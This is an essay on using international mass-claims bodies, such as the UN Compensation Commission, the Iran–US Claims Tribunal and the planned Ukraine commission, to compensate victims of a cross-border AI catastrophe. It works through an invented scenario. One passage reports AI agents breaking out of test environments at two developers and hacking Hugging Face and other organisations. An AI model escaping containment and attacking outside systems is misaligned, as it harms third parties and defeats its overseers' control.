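# International mass-claims commissions as machinery for compensating a global AI catastrophe

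## What a mass-claims commission does, and what an AI catastrophe would ask of it

A mass-claims commission decides very many compensation claims from one event by common rules and grouped procedures, instead of giving each claimant a separate trial. Because the claims share an origin, the same questions of fact and law recur. States have mostly set up such commissions after wars and revolutions. International law has no fixed definition of them, as Giroud and Moss note in *Mass Claims Processes under Public International Law*. Some are tribunals much like courts, while others work more like an insurer's claims department. Holtzmann (2003), in *Mass Claims Processes*, counted at least ten since 1980, with about 4.5 million claims in total.

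Britain and the United States created two claims commissions as early as 1794, under the Jay Treaty. One made more than 500 awards over seized merchant ships. The other, on colonial-era debts, failed because the British and American members could not agree on basic points. Scores of commissions followed, but those that dealt with the First World War became notorious for delay. After 1945 governments generally preferred lump-sum settlements, in which one payment closes all claims and the receiving state divides the money among its own people. Giroud and Moss count more than 200 of these settlements by 1995. Governments returned to international commissions in the 1980s and 1990s, helped by computers and by methods that American courts had developed for class actions, in which one suit stands for many plaintiffs.

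Nobody has yet built a commission for harm caused by an AI system.

### Why ordinary courts fail

Suppose one AI failure hurts millions of people in dozens of countries. A court can hear a victim's case only if it has jurisdiction over the defendant, and it must then decide which country's law applies. Neither step is easy, even with one victim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, but the dispute raised both issues. A victim who wins at home may still have to enforce the judgment in the country where the defendant keeps its assets.

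A person who has lost $2,000 cannot pay a lawyer and a computer expert to show how an AI system failed. The courts could not cope if everyone sued. If three million people each had a one-hour hearing, and each judge sat 1,500 hours a year, the hearings alone would take 2,000 judge-years. International arbitration is no quicker. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal worked case by case and never found a way to deal with its roughly 2,800 small claims, which the two governments eventually settled for a lump sum.

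Courts hearing separate cases can also reach different conclusions about who is liable. Two patients harmed by the same outage may sue in two countries, where one judge blames the hospital and the other blames the company that made the software. Each judgment may be reasonable on the evidence presented, but if only one of those defendants has the money to pay, only one patient will be compensated for the harm they both suffered.

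The last difficulty is that the defendant may owe more than it has. The first claimants to win would then collect in full and later ones would get nothing, so compensation would depend on how fast each claimant's court moved. National law partly solves this through class actions, which can join many victims in one suit, and bankruptcy law, which makes creditors share what is left. These tools work tolerably well within one country but much less well across forty, because a judge in one state has little power to make claimants elsewhere wait.

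### The UN Compensation Commission

The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC), which handled claims for Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait, is the largest mass-claims commission so far and the best evidence on how the method works. The Security Council created it in 1991, and it closed in December 2022. It was an administrative fact-finding body, not a court, as its former head Kazazi stresses in *United Nations Compensation Commission and Liability for Use of Force* (2018). It could work this way because Security Council resolution 687 had already affirmed that Iraq was liable. A levy on Iraq's oil exports funded it.

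The UNCC had three organs. The Governing Council, with the same fifteen member states as the Security Council, made the rules and approved the awards. No state had a veto, and all 277 decisions passed by consensus, according to the commission's final report, which Gaffey (2022) sent to the Security Council with *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*. Panels of commissioners, independent experts who usually sat in threes, reviewed the claims and recommended an amount for each. The commissioners on the 19 panels came from more than 30 countries and included lawyers, engineers, accountants and insurance specialists. A secretariat in Geneva, which had more than 300 staff at its busiest, supported their work.

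The Governing Council sorted claims into six categories, A to F. The figures below come from the UN Compensation Commission's own accounts. Category E here includes a small group of export-guarantee claims that spanned E and F.

| Category | Type of claim | Claims filed | Sum sought | Sum awarded | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Departure from Iraq or Kuwait | 923,158 | $3.5 billion | $3.1 billion | 91% |
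| B | Serious injury or death | 5,734 | $20 million | $13 million | 67% |
| C | Individual losses up to $100,000 | 1,738,237 | $11.5 billion | $5.2 billion | 45% |
| D | Individual losses above $100,000 | 11,915 | $16.5 billion | $3.3 billion | 20% |
| E | Companies | 6,694 | $84.9 billion | $26.6 billion | 31% |
| F | Governments and international organizations | 393 | $236.1 billion | $14.1 billion | 6% |
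| All | | 2,686,131 | $352.5 billion | $52.4 billion | 15% |

About 1.5 million claimants succeeded, and all of the $52.4 billion was available to them by January 2022. Gaffey's report treats the gap between the sums sought and awarded as a sign of thorough review. Thorough review explains part of the gap, but almost no claimants received a share close to the overall 15 percent. People who claimed for departure got nearly everything they asked for, largely because the Governing Council had fixed the amounts beforehand and left little room to ask for more, while governments got 6 percent of the $236 billion they sought.

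Of the UNCC's 2.7 million claims, roughly 1.24 million arrived in one consolidated filing from Egypt's central bank, on behalf of Egyptians who had worked in Iraq. Individuals made up 99.7 percent of the successful claimants, but 77.7 percent of the money went to companies, governments and other public bodies. The UNCC combined a very large operation that paid small sums to people by simple rules with a small one that examined a few thousand high-value claims.

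### From registration to payment

Individuals had to file claims with the UNCC through their governments, which gave out the forms and sent the completed ones to Geneva. Three UN agencies did the same for people who had no government to act for them. The secretariat registered each claim, coded it for the computer and, where it could, grouped it with others that alleged the same type of loss on similar facts. It then checked that each claim met the formal requirements, and claimants had a set time to fix any that did not. Every quarter, the head of the secretariat reported on the new claims and the legal questions they raised to the Governing Council, Iraq and the governments that had filed claims.

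Next the secretariat passed the claims to a panel in instalments. For each loss, the panel had to decide whether it was direct, meaning that the invasion had caused it closely enough to justify compensation, whether the claimant had really suffered it, and what it was worth. When many claims raised the same issue, the panel tried to resolve it in the first instalment and then applied the answer to all later ones. Most of the saving in a mass-claims process comes from this step, because the commission argues about a question once and the staff then only check and calculate. The UNCC dropped detailed individual review altogether for the smallest claims. The rules allowed a panel six months for ordinary claims and up to eighteen months for some of the largest.

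The panel then sent its recommendations to the Governing Council, which could raise or lower the amounts. The Council could also send claims back for further review, but never did. Its decisions could not be appealed. By 2005 the Council had approved 179 panel reports and the review of claims was over.

Payment took much longer. The UNCC gave priority to individuals with small claims and finished paying the largest award, to Kuwait, only in January 2022. The UNCC's *Important Notice* states that the commission paid governments, never claimants directly. Each government had six months to pass the money on and three more to report that it had done so. If it could not find a claimant within a year, it had to return that person's money.

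This work cost the UNCC $426 million over its lifetime, or about $159 per claim. No court system could process claims for nearly so little, but the figure excludes costs that fell on governments and claimants. Governments did much of the collecting of claims and paying of awards, and could keep up to 1.5 percent of smaller awards and 3 percent of larger ones as a fee. Claimants paid for any lawyers they hired to prepare their claims.

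Different institutions can handle different stages, and the stages can start at different times. A Register of Damage for Ukraine is already taking claims for harm from Russia's invasion, and had 210,000 in 44 categories by November, according to Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026). The commission meant to decide these claims does not exist yet. In October its founding treaty had 10 of the 25 ratifications it needs, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). Registering claims early at least preserves evidence, which may matter more for AI harm than for damage to a shelled house, because companies often delete computer logs within weeks or months.

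### How an AI failure differs from an invasion

Claimants before the UNCC did not have to prove that Iraq was responsible, only that their losses resulted directly from its invasion and occupation of Kuwait. Kazazi attributes this advantage to the simple, undisputed breach of the UN Charter and to unusual cooperation in the Security Council at the end of the Cold War. He thinks this combination is unlikely to recur.

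An AI catastrophe would probably lack both. The party at the start of the chain would be a developer, the company that trains an AI model and releases or runs it. A developer can go bankrupt, whereas Iraq remained a state with oil to sell for the thirty years it took to pay. Other companies and users stand between the developer and the victim. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the firm is easier to hold liable than the American developer, and it is legally unsettled whether the developer owes anything.

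A commission may also find it harder to trace causes and set the dates it covers after an AI catastrophe than after an invasion. Once a developer has published a model, other companies can copy it, retrain it and build it into products for hospitals, banks or armed forces, and every copy may contain an error from the original. Because the copies then differ, an expert may be unable to tell whether a failure came from the original training, a later change or the way a customer used the product. The UNCC could limit its work to losses from an invasion and occupation that ran from 2 August 1990 to 2 March 1991, but a faulty program might fail in one country in March and in another the following winter.

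A small preview came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke out of test environments at two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's hacked three organisations. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In the United States, the Hugging Face breach has gone to the ordinary courts. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September, and California sued in November (Stanciuc 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

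The nonprofit relies on a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Even if the nonprofit wins, the precedent would be of limited use in a catastrophe. The law removes one defence in one American state, but it provides no way to determine which of six companies in a supply chain caused an outage in Nairobi. The breaches were also unusually easy to trace, because the developers were testing their own models and disclosed what had happened.

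Tran's January 2026 paper is the fullest attempt to think through compensation for AI harm that crosses borders. She argues that such harm follows from the way the industry is built, with data, training, deployment and injury often in different countries. She also points out that courts and insurance markets differ widely between countries, so a victim's chance of compensation depends on where they live. For the largest harms, private insurance would run out everywhere.

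She then surveys what other fields have done. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international vaccine programmes paid injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Nuclear treaties make a reactor's operator liable regardless of fault, and add layers of public money to private insurance. The International Monetary Fund lets states act together quickly in a financial crisis. Tran finds useful features in each, but also problems with all of them. Public money for AI victims might leave the profits with the companies and the losses with taxpayers, and the case for it is weaker than with vaccines, which plainly serve the public. The nuclear rule needs one obvious party to carry the liability. A reactor has a wealthy operator, but the last company in an AI supply chain may be a start-up. Tran "does not propose a specific institutional design", which leaves open how anyone would handle the claims.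 Claims commissions have far more experience with this than the nuclear or vaccine schemes.

### An invented case

To see what the work would involve, it helps to have numbers. The following disaster is invented, and so are all its figures.

An AI agent system, trained by a private developer and built by other companies into their products, disrupts hospitals, electricity supply and payment systems in 40 countries. A commission receives claims, rejects the invalid ones and values the rest. Its awards total $160 billion.

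| Invented case: type of award | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20,000 | $250,000 | $5 billion |
| Serious injuries | 100,000 | $50,000 | $5 billion |
| Small losses | 3 million | $2,000 | $6 billion |
| Companies | | | $80 billion |
| Governments | | | $64 billion |
| All valid awards | | | $160 billion |

The fund that is to pay them holds $40 billion at the start, a quarter of what it owes.

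The hypothetical awards are worth about three times what the UNCC awarded, and about twice as many individual claims succeed. Individuals receive $16 billion, or 10 percent of the total, compared with 22 percent at the UNCC. If claimants asked for as much relative to their awards as the UNCC's claimants did, they would file for more than $1 trillion. Most of the excess over the awards would probably come from a few hundred government claims rather than from the three million people with small losses.

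Existing compensation schemes provide far less than this. According to Tran, Western Europe's nuclear liability treaty, the Paris Convention, and its supplement together require at least €1.5 billion of cover across all layers. That is about a hundredth of the invented total. The $40 billion in the fund is therefore a generous figure, and it assumes that somebody has agreed, or been forced, to pay it in.

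## Settling who is responsible before claims are heard

Anyone claiming compensation from a state under international law normally has to show that the state committed the act, that the act was unlawful, that it caused a loss, and what the loss was worth. The first two questions are the same for all victims of one event, and the state has a strong reason to contest them because winning on either defeats every claim at once. The Security Council settled both questions before the UNCC received its first claim, so the panels of commissioners had only the losses to decide.

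The Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda in the International Court of Justice gives some idea of the time this saved. The case, over Uganda's military operations in eastern Congo, began in 1999. The Court held Uganda responsible in 2005 and set compensation at $325 million in 2022. The UNCC processed 2.7 million claims in about fourteen years. The comparison is rough because the two governments spent years after 2005 negotiating, but deciding responsibility alone took six years for a single claimant.

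### Resolutions 687 and 692

Paragraph 16 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* reaffirmed that Iraq was "liable under international law for any direct loss" that its unlawful invasion and occupation of Kuwait had caused to foreign governments, people and companies, including damage to the environment. The Council passed the resolution on 3 April 1991, five weeks after the fighting stopped. The liability did not cover debts that Iraq had run up before the invasion. Later paragraphs created a fund and a commission to run it, and gave the Secretary-General 30 days to work out the details.

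Little judging remained once Iraq's responsibility was settled. In his plan for the commission, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraph 19* (1991), the Secretary-General called it a political organ and thought that only disputed claims would need something like a judge. In 1990 Iraq had defended its annexation of Kuwait by asserting a historic title to the country, but a panel valuing a shopkeeper's looted stock did not have to consider that argument.

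The Council relied on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, even without their consent, once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It still sought and obtained Iraq's agreement. Graefrath (1995) traces the steps in *Iraqi Reparations and the Security Council*. In October 1990, with Iraqi troops still in Kuwait, the Council reminded Iraq of its liability and invited states to start collecting information on claims. On 2 March 1991 it demanded that Iraq accept liability in principle, and Iraq agreed the next day. Resolution 687 then made the formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance of all its terms, which came on 6 April. Twelve members had voted for the resolution, Cuba had voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen had abstained.

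The UN Security Council's *Resolution 692 (1991)* followed on 20 May and established the UNCC and its fund, by fourteen votes to none with Cuba abstaining. It also provided for the possibility that Iraq would refuse to pay: if the Governing Council reported noncompliance, the Security Council intended to keep or reimpose the ban on buying Iraqi oil. The Secretary-General had warned that every way of collecting the money depended on Iraq's cooperation, and he wanted to avoid pursuing Iraq through the courts of many countries. Paragraph 16 would not have raised any money by itself. The Security Council had leverage because Iraq needed to sell oil and the Council decided whether anyone could buy it.

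### A political body makes a legal finding

Graefrath, a former member of the UN's International Law Commission, thought people accepted the scheme's legitimacy too readily. He quoted Garmise, who pointed out that the Charter gives neither the UN nor the Security Council any specific power over war reparations. Both thought the scheme resembled the Versailles Treaty of 1919, under which Germany faced an open-ended bill, backed by the threat of force, and had no real part in the process. Graefrath also thought the Council was selective, because it had never tried to enforce the General Assembly's repeated affirmations that Palestinians and other Arabs were owed compensation for resources lost under Israeli occupation. Iraq protested a week after resolution 692 that the scheme endangered "all concepts of justice and equity".

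On liability alone, though, it is hard to imagine a court deciding differently. Iraq had sent an army into another UN member and announced that the country no longer existed, which violated one of the Charter's clearest prohibitions. Even Graefrath accepts that paragraph 16 matches the duty to make reparation under general international law. The Council was restating an obligation that Iraq already had.

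This reply does not answer the rest of the objection. Even if a political body may declare that an invader must pay, it is harder to justify that body deciding what each claimant gets and collecting the money while the debtor has only a limited chance to answer. Iraq did consent, but Graefrath argues that it had no choice, because the Council's authorisation to use force and the embargo were both still in effect. The law of treaties voids agreements that a state extracts by unlawful force. Since the Council had authorised the force against Iraq, the consent probably stands, but it is poor evidence that Iraq thought the terms fair.

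A political body can therefore settle responsibility in advance with little harm only when the case is so clear that any competent court would reach the same finding. Competent courts would disagree about an AI failure that passes through a developer, a software firm and a hospital, so the critics of resolution 687 would have a much stronger point in such a case.

### The treaty route for Ukraine

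The Security Council could not repeat its finding when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because Russia is a permanent member and vetoed even a resolution deploring the invasion. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, recognised in November 2022 that Russia must make reparation, and recommended a register of the damage. The vote was 94 to 14, with 73 abstentions. Because the Assembly can only recommend, governments that wanted something binding had to write a treaty. They did so through the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that had expelled Russia in 2022.

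About 55 delegations negotiated the convention establishing the International Claims Commission for Ukraine in 2025, according to Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine* (2026). On 16 December, less than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion, 34 states and the EU signed it in The Hague. The article reports no known modern parallel for a body that would decide mass claims by individuals against a permanent member of the Security Council.

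The scheme has three parts. The first, the Register of Damage, which governments set up in May 2023, collects claims and evidence and checks whether claims are eligible, but does not decide what anyone should get. It took its first claims in April 2024 and opened its last categories, including environmental damage and lost access to healthcare and education, in September 2026 (Council of Europe, *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims*, 2026). The second part, the claims commission, will decide the claims. The third, a compensation fund, may follow if governments can agree on one.

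The *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2026), divides the work much as the UNCC did. Panels recommend amounts, and a council of nine to fifteen member states approves the recommendations or sends them back. Under Article 3, the commission must treat Russia as responsible for all damage from its internationally wrongful acts in or against Ukraine since 24 February 2022, including the aggression itself. If a shell destroyed a family's house, the family should not have to show that that strike broke the laws of war, because the whole invasion was unlawful.

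The treaty settles responsibility before the panels hear claims, as resolution 687 did for the UNCC. Russia has not agreed to the treaty and is not bound by it. Russia may join, but only if it accepts responsibility, repays the other members' costs, and undertakes to pay the awards or "some other amount agreed to by Ukraine". The last option leaves room for a lump-sum settlement. Most members can leave on a year's notice, but Russia would have to wait up to ten years.

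The commission's members expect Russia to fund the awards, and Article 21 frees everyone else from any duty to do so. A claimant cannot enforce an award in a member's courts unless that member's law expressly allows it. The treaty does not cover the Russian state assets that Western institutions have frozen, because governments disagree about whether they may use them for reparations. Members do have to pay for the administration, but that is cheap. The Register's whole budget for 2025 was about €7.4 million. If the commission cannot find the money for its next twelve months of work, the members must wind it up.

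Even on these undemanding terms, ratification has been slow. The treaty needs 25 ratifications from signatories whose contributions cover at least half of the Register's 2025 budget. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, said in an interview with Ukrinform, *Ален Берсе, генеральний секретар Ради Європи* (2026), that it had 12 on 1 December 2026, from eleven states and the EU. It had 41 signatures. Ukraine's representative in Strasbourg, Mykola Tochytskyi, blamed domestic procedure, according to ZMINA. Some parliaments vote in several stages, and some may leave the final vote until after an election.

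The budget condition may be as hard to meet as the required number of ratifications, since large countries contribute most. In early July the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*) listed Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Sweden, Ukraine and the EU as having ratified. Britain, France, Germany and Italy had only signed. Ukrinform's *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України* (2026) reported in October that the German parliament had since approved the treaty.

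All twelve ratifications have come since late April. If that pace holds, the other thirteen will arrive in the summer of 2027, and the treaty will take effect three to four months later. Members must then take over the Register and appoint commissioners, and each of the largest contributors can block either step. A first award before 2028 looks unlikely.

In Ukrinform's *Генсек Ради Європи про правосуддя щодо Росії* (2026), Berset admits that he does not know how anyone will make Russia pay, but argues that it would be wrong to delay the first step for that reason. He has a point, because a reasoned total of what Russia owes would be useful in any peace negotiation, and evidence gets harder to collect every year. But Tochytskyi told his audience that people expect at least a first real payment, and that trust in the scheme will not grow until they see one.

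### The veto after an AI catastrophe

The Security Council could probably treat a large AI failure as a threat to international peace and security, as it did the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. A failure that closed hospitals and payment systems in 40 countries would seem to qualify. But a binding resolution needs nine of the fifteen members in favour and no permanent member against. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, and each could block a finding against one of its own. Britain and France also have vetoes and host developers, with Google DeepMind based in London and Mistral in Paris. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which covers responses to threats to the peace.

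A home state would only have to refrain from using its veto once, on the founding resolution. The UNCC's Governing Council had no veto and could make almost all decisions with nine votes, so no single power could stop an award after the founding resolution passed. The same would presumably hold for an AI commission on this model, and a government that knew this would be more reluctant to let the resolution pass.

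If 40 governments began seizing a developer's data centres and bank accounts, the developer's home state might still let a resolution through, preferring one international process with a cap on the total bill. But it would want that process to replace all others, which the UNCC never did. Under the United Nations plan, claimants were expected to go on suing Iraq in national courts, and the plan called only for preventing anyone from collecting more than their loss. An AI commission that allowed other lawsuits to continue would therefore offer little to the home state, whose vote it would need.

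Governments could also follow the Ukrainian example and write a treaty without the developer's home state. They could include a clause like Article 3 that treats the developer as responsible, and their commission could start work on that basis. The commission might well have no money to pay its awards. These governments would have one advantage over Ukraine, because a developer earns revenue in the countries it has harmed, and those countries can make access to their customers depend on accepting the commission's terms. Iraq accepted resolution 687 partly because it could not sell oil otherwise. The threat would be less effective if those countries' hospitals and banks could not run without the developer's products.

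### When a developer's conduct counts as its state's

The discussion so far assumes that the respondent is known. Iraq's army was an organ of the Iraqi state, so nobody had to ask whether Iraq was answerable for what it did. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which the Ukraine treaty refers to in its preamble, make a state responsible for its own organs and for bodies that exercise governmental authority. A state also answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it adopts as its own. When a private developer trains a model and sells access to it, its conduct ordinarily fits none of these descriptions, even if the developer is registered in the country, pays taxes there or has a government licence.

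Government funding and encouragement are not enough either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that it was not responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, research grants and cheap electricity would not make a government responsible for what a developer's model did. State ownership is not enough by itself, so China would not be responsible for a company's model merely because the state held shares in the company. A government that ran the model itself, for example in a military operation, would be responsible for the consequences.

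A claimant could instead accuse the state of its own failure to prevent the harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the same court held Albania liable for mines in its waters that damaged British warships. The court found that Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning, but not that it had laid them. If a government had tested a model, learned that it could escape control and let the developer release it anyway, the claimant would have a respectable argument. If the government had tested nothing, the claimant would have to establish how much testing international law requires, which no treaty or court has settled. Lawyers could spend years arguing over that, and a commission is supposed to begin after such arguments have ended.

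In the hypothetical case the developer is private, so no state is responsible for the disaster. A Security Council resolution declaring the developer's home state liable would create a new obligation, whereas paragraph 16 restated one that Iraq already had.

### Agreeing in advance, settling, or skipping the question

A state can, however, agree beforehand to accept liability for damage its companies cause. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state is liable, without proof of fault, for damage on the ground from any object launched by it or from its territory. The two leading space powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, both joined. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor came down over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and three years later the Soviet Union agreed to pay half of that without admitting liability. An AI treaty could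 similarly make states liable for damage caused by their developers. It could also follow the nuclear treaties and place the liability on one company in the supply chain.

The main attraction of such a treaty is that the years of negotiation and ratification would come before anyone was hurt. But its members would take on far more than members of the Ukraine treaty do. The states that have been slow to ratify that treaty owe nothing under it, whereas the United States and China would take on most of the potential liability worldwide. The space powers did accept a lopsided burden in 1972, but they could expect to pay little for damage from falling satellites. A treaty is also no use if the country responsible hasn't joined. Nuclear liability conventions had existed for more than twenty years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, but the Soviet Union belonged to none of them and paid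 its neighbours nothing.

A lump-sum settlement requires no finding of responsibility, and the respondent usually admits none, as when European banks and manufacturers settled Holocaust-era claims. A settlement is likely to be quicker than a resolution or a treaty if the developer wants to end the lawsuits and the governments can give up their citizens' claims. But the parties may fix the amount before anyone has counted the losses. In the invented case, negotiators might agree on $40 billion three months after the disaster and learn two years later that the valid awards total $160 billion. If the settlement had closed all claims, the victims would bear the $120 billion difference. Settling with the developer also leaves open what the other companies in the supply chain owe.

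The remaining option is to pay victims without deciding who was at fault. The US Congress did this eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by creating a compensation fund, which paid about $7 billion to some 5,500 claimants in under three years. Claimants gave up the right to sue the airlines, and nobody had to establish whether airport security had been negligent. Taxpayers financed the fund, which is the outcome Tran warns about for AI, but the companies can equally finance a no-fault fund.

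Under a rule of this kind, claimants don't have to prove who was at fault, but they still have to prove what caused their loss. That was clear after the September 11 attacks, because everybody knew which planes had hit which buildings. After an AI failure, a family would have no way to tell whether a death during a blackout in Nairobi was due to the faulty agent system or to an ordinary power cut. An AI commission would need a technical inquiry, similar to an air-accident investigation, to establish which systems failed, where and when. Claimants would then only have to show that they were there and what they lost. The inquiry would settle cause for all claimants, as paragraph 16 of Resolution 687 settled responsibility, and engineers are better placed than diplomats to do this. It would still depend on the developer and its customers handing over their logs.

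No-fault payment suits individuals better than companies and governments. In the invented case, the fund could pay every individual's award, $16 billion in all, before anyone settles who was to blame. The other $144 billion is owed to companies and governments. Some of the companies built the faulty system into their own products, and some of the governments may have approved it for use in hospitals. The commission has to determine how far such a claimant caused its own loss, and perhaps other people's, before paying it anything.

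## Choosing between a court and an administrative commission

The company and the developer will give different accounts of the same failure, so documents alone will rarely be enough to determine how much of its loss the company caused itself. A court hears both sides and decides between them, while an administrative commission like the UNCC applies rules to documents and the respondent takes little part. The main modern example of a court for mass claims is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which has sat in The Hague since 1981 and still has cases to decide.

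### A tribunal that came out of a bargain

In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage, and the United States froze Iran's assets. American companies that had lost property or contracts in the Iranian revolution sued Iran in American courts, where judges tied up Iranian property as security. Algeria mediated, and on 19 January 1981 it issued two statements of what each government had promised, now known as the Algiers Declarations. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) required Iran to free the 52 hostages and the United States to return Iran's assets and end all lawsuits by Americans against Iran in US courts. The claims would go to a new tribunal for binding arbitration.

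Once a claimant filed with the Tribunal, the declarations barred every court from hearing the same claim, which gave Iran a protection that Iraq never had. In 2014 the Tribunal ordered the United States to pay Iran $842,468 for legal costs in American suits that the United States should have ended, according to the American Society of International Law.

The bargain also excluded some victims. The Tribunal hears claims about debts, contracts, expropriations and other interference with property. The hostages could not claim for their captivity, as the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Introduction* explains. Americans injured by revolutionary crowds could not claim either, unless the crowds' acts counted as the government's. If governments set up an AI tribunal through a deal, they too could exclude the worst-hurt victims to reach agreement.

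### How the Tribunal decides a case

Iran and the United States each appoint three of the nine members, and those six choose the other three from other countries. Most cases are assigned at random to one of three chambers, each with an Iranian appointee, an American appointee and a member from a third country. All nine members together hear disputes between the two governments and important questions that a chamber refers to them.

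The Tribunal adapted its procedure from the UN's standard rules for commercial arbitration. The claimant files a statement and evidence, the respondent answers, and both can argue at a hearing before the members issue a written award with reasons. A respondent government can also bring a counterclaim if it arises from the same contract or events. No one had decided in advance that Iran was responsible, as the Security Council later did for Iraq. An American company therefore had to prove that Iran had taken its factory or broken its contract, and Iran could contest every step.

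At the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, claimants seeking $250,000 or more presented their own cases, and their governments presented the smaller ones. The tribunal received about 1,000 large claims and 2,800 small ones by the deadline of 19 January 1982, according to its *About* page.

### The security account

Under the declarations, a winner can enforce an award in any country's courts. American claimants had something better, a bank account that already contained Iran's money. In a later case about this account, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2000) described how it worked:

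1. In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian deposits from American banks to a Dutch bank.
2. The Dutch bank put $1 billion of this into the security account, in the name of Algeria's central bank, and sent the rest to Iran.
3. When an American claimant won, the bank paid the award from the account.
4. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, the bank notified Iran, which had to top it up promptly. Interest went into a separate account that Iran could use for this purpose.
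5. Once the Tribunal's president certifies that Iran has satisfied every award, Iran gets back whatever is left.

Iran itself had proposed the $1 billion deposit and the $500 million minimum balance in December 1980, and it replenished the account for many years. It stopped doing so after some large awards reduced the balance to $254 million on 5 November 1992.

The United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in 1993. By the hearing six years later, Iran counted only two remaining private claims against it, worth at most $62 million before interest, and saw no need to set aside $500 million to secure them. Iran also argued that oil prices had fallen, that it had fought a long war with Iraq, and that no state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation. The United States relied on the text requiring the guarantee, which made no exception for a shrinking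 caseload.

In December 2000 the Tribunal agreed with the Americans but issued no order, because it expected Iran to comply. Iran did not comply, so in *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) the Tribunal formally requested Iran to refill the account, but acknowledged that it could not enforce its decisions. It also refused to make Iran's own claims wait until Iran complied.

By then the breach hardly mattered to private claimants. Iran had told the Tribunal that it had paid all their awards and that the account still held ample funds. The scheme worked because the United States controlled the first billion dollars before anyone filed a claim. The part that relied on Iran's later cooperation lasted eleven years. An AI commission should therefore secure as much money as it can at the start, and count on later payments only while the developer still wants something from the governments concerned.

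In the hypothetical case, the fund starts with enough to pay 25 percent of the eventual awards, whereas Iran's first deposit covered about 40 percent of what the Tribunal ordered it to pay Americans. Iran could pay the rest from its oil revenue. The developer would have to pay another $120 billion while customers in 40 countries were deciding whether to trust its products again.

No such account secures awards against the United States. In 2020 the Tribunal ordered the United States to pay Iran about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (Smyth, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the United States has complied.

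### Forty-five years of cases

By 2016 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had ordered Iran to pay Americans more than $2.5 billion, as Al-Monitor (2016) reported. The Tribunal took about two decades to finish roughly 1,000 large private claims. Only cases between the two governments remain, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*. The Tribunal hears these one at a time. Judge Brower, who had served on the Tribunal since 1983, expected each to take up to five years of work (*Statement of Judge Charles N. Brower*).

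Most of Iran's pending claims concern military equipment that it bought under the shah and never received. Iran filed the largest case in 1982. Smyth reports that the Tribunal heard it in 2019 and was still deliberating in February 2026, and that the outstanding claims may be worth tens of billions of dollars. In 2016 the United States agreed to pay $400 million plus $1.3 billion in interest to settle part of the dispute, a claim that Iran had filed in 1981 (Iran Times, 2016).

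The Tribunal also has yet to decide a case that Iran brought in 1996 over American sanctions and alleged covert operations. In early 2026 Iran reportedly filed another, over American military operations. Disputes about the declarations have no filing deadline, so new ones can arrive for as long as the Tribunal exists. Delay is bad for a shopkeeper waiting for $2,000, but it may suit governments, which can trade pending claims in negotiations, as Smyth suggests Iran might.

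### What happened to the small claims

The Tribunal concentrated on the large claims in the 1980s and left most of the small ones pending. In 1985 the US Congress authorised the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, an agency in the Justice Department that decides Americans' claims against foreign governments, to take over the small claims if Iran and the United States agreed on a sum to settle them. The two governments agreed on $105 million in May 1990.

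Besides the pending claims, this lump sum covered claims that the Tribunal had dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, claims that people had withdrawn or filed too late, and old American government loans to Iran. The State Department allotted $55 million to the loans and $50 million to the private claimants, according to the Justice Department's *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014). The US government therefore had its own claim on the money it was dividing.

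The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission then worked quickly, disposing of 3,066 claims in under five years. It sent each claimant a proposed decision, which became final after thirty days if the claimant did not object. It made 1,066 awards, denied 1,422 claims and dismissed 578, some of them because it could no longer find the claimants.

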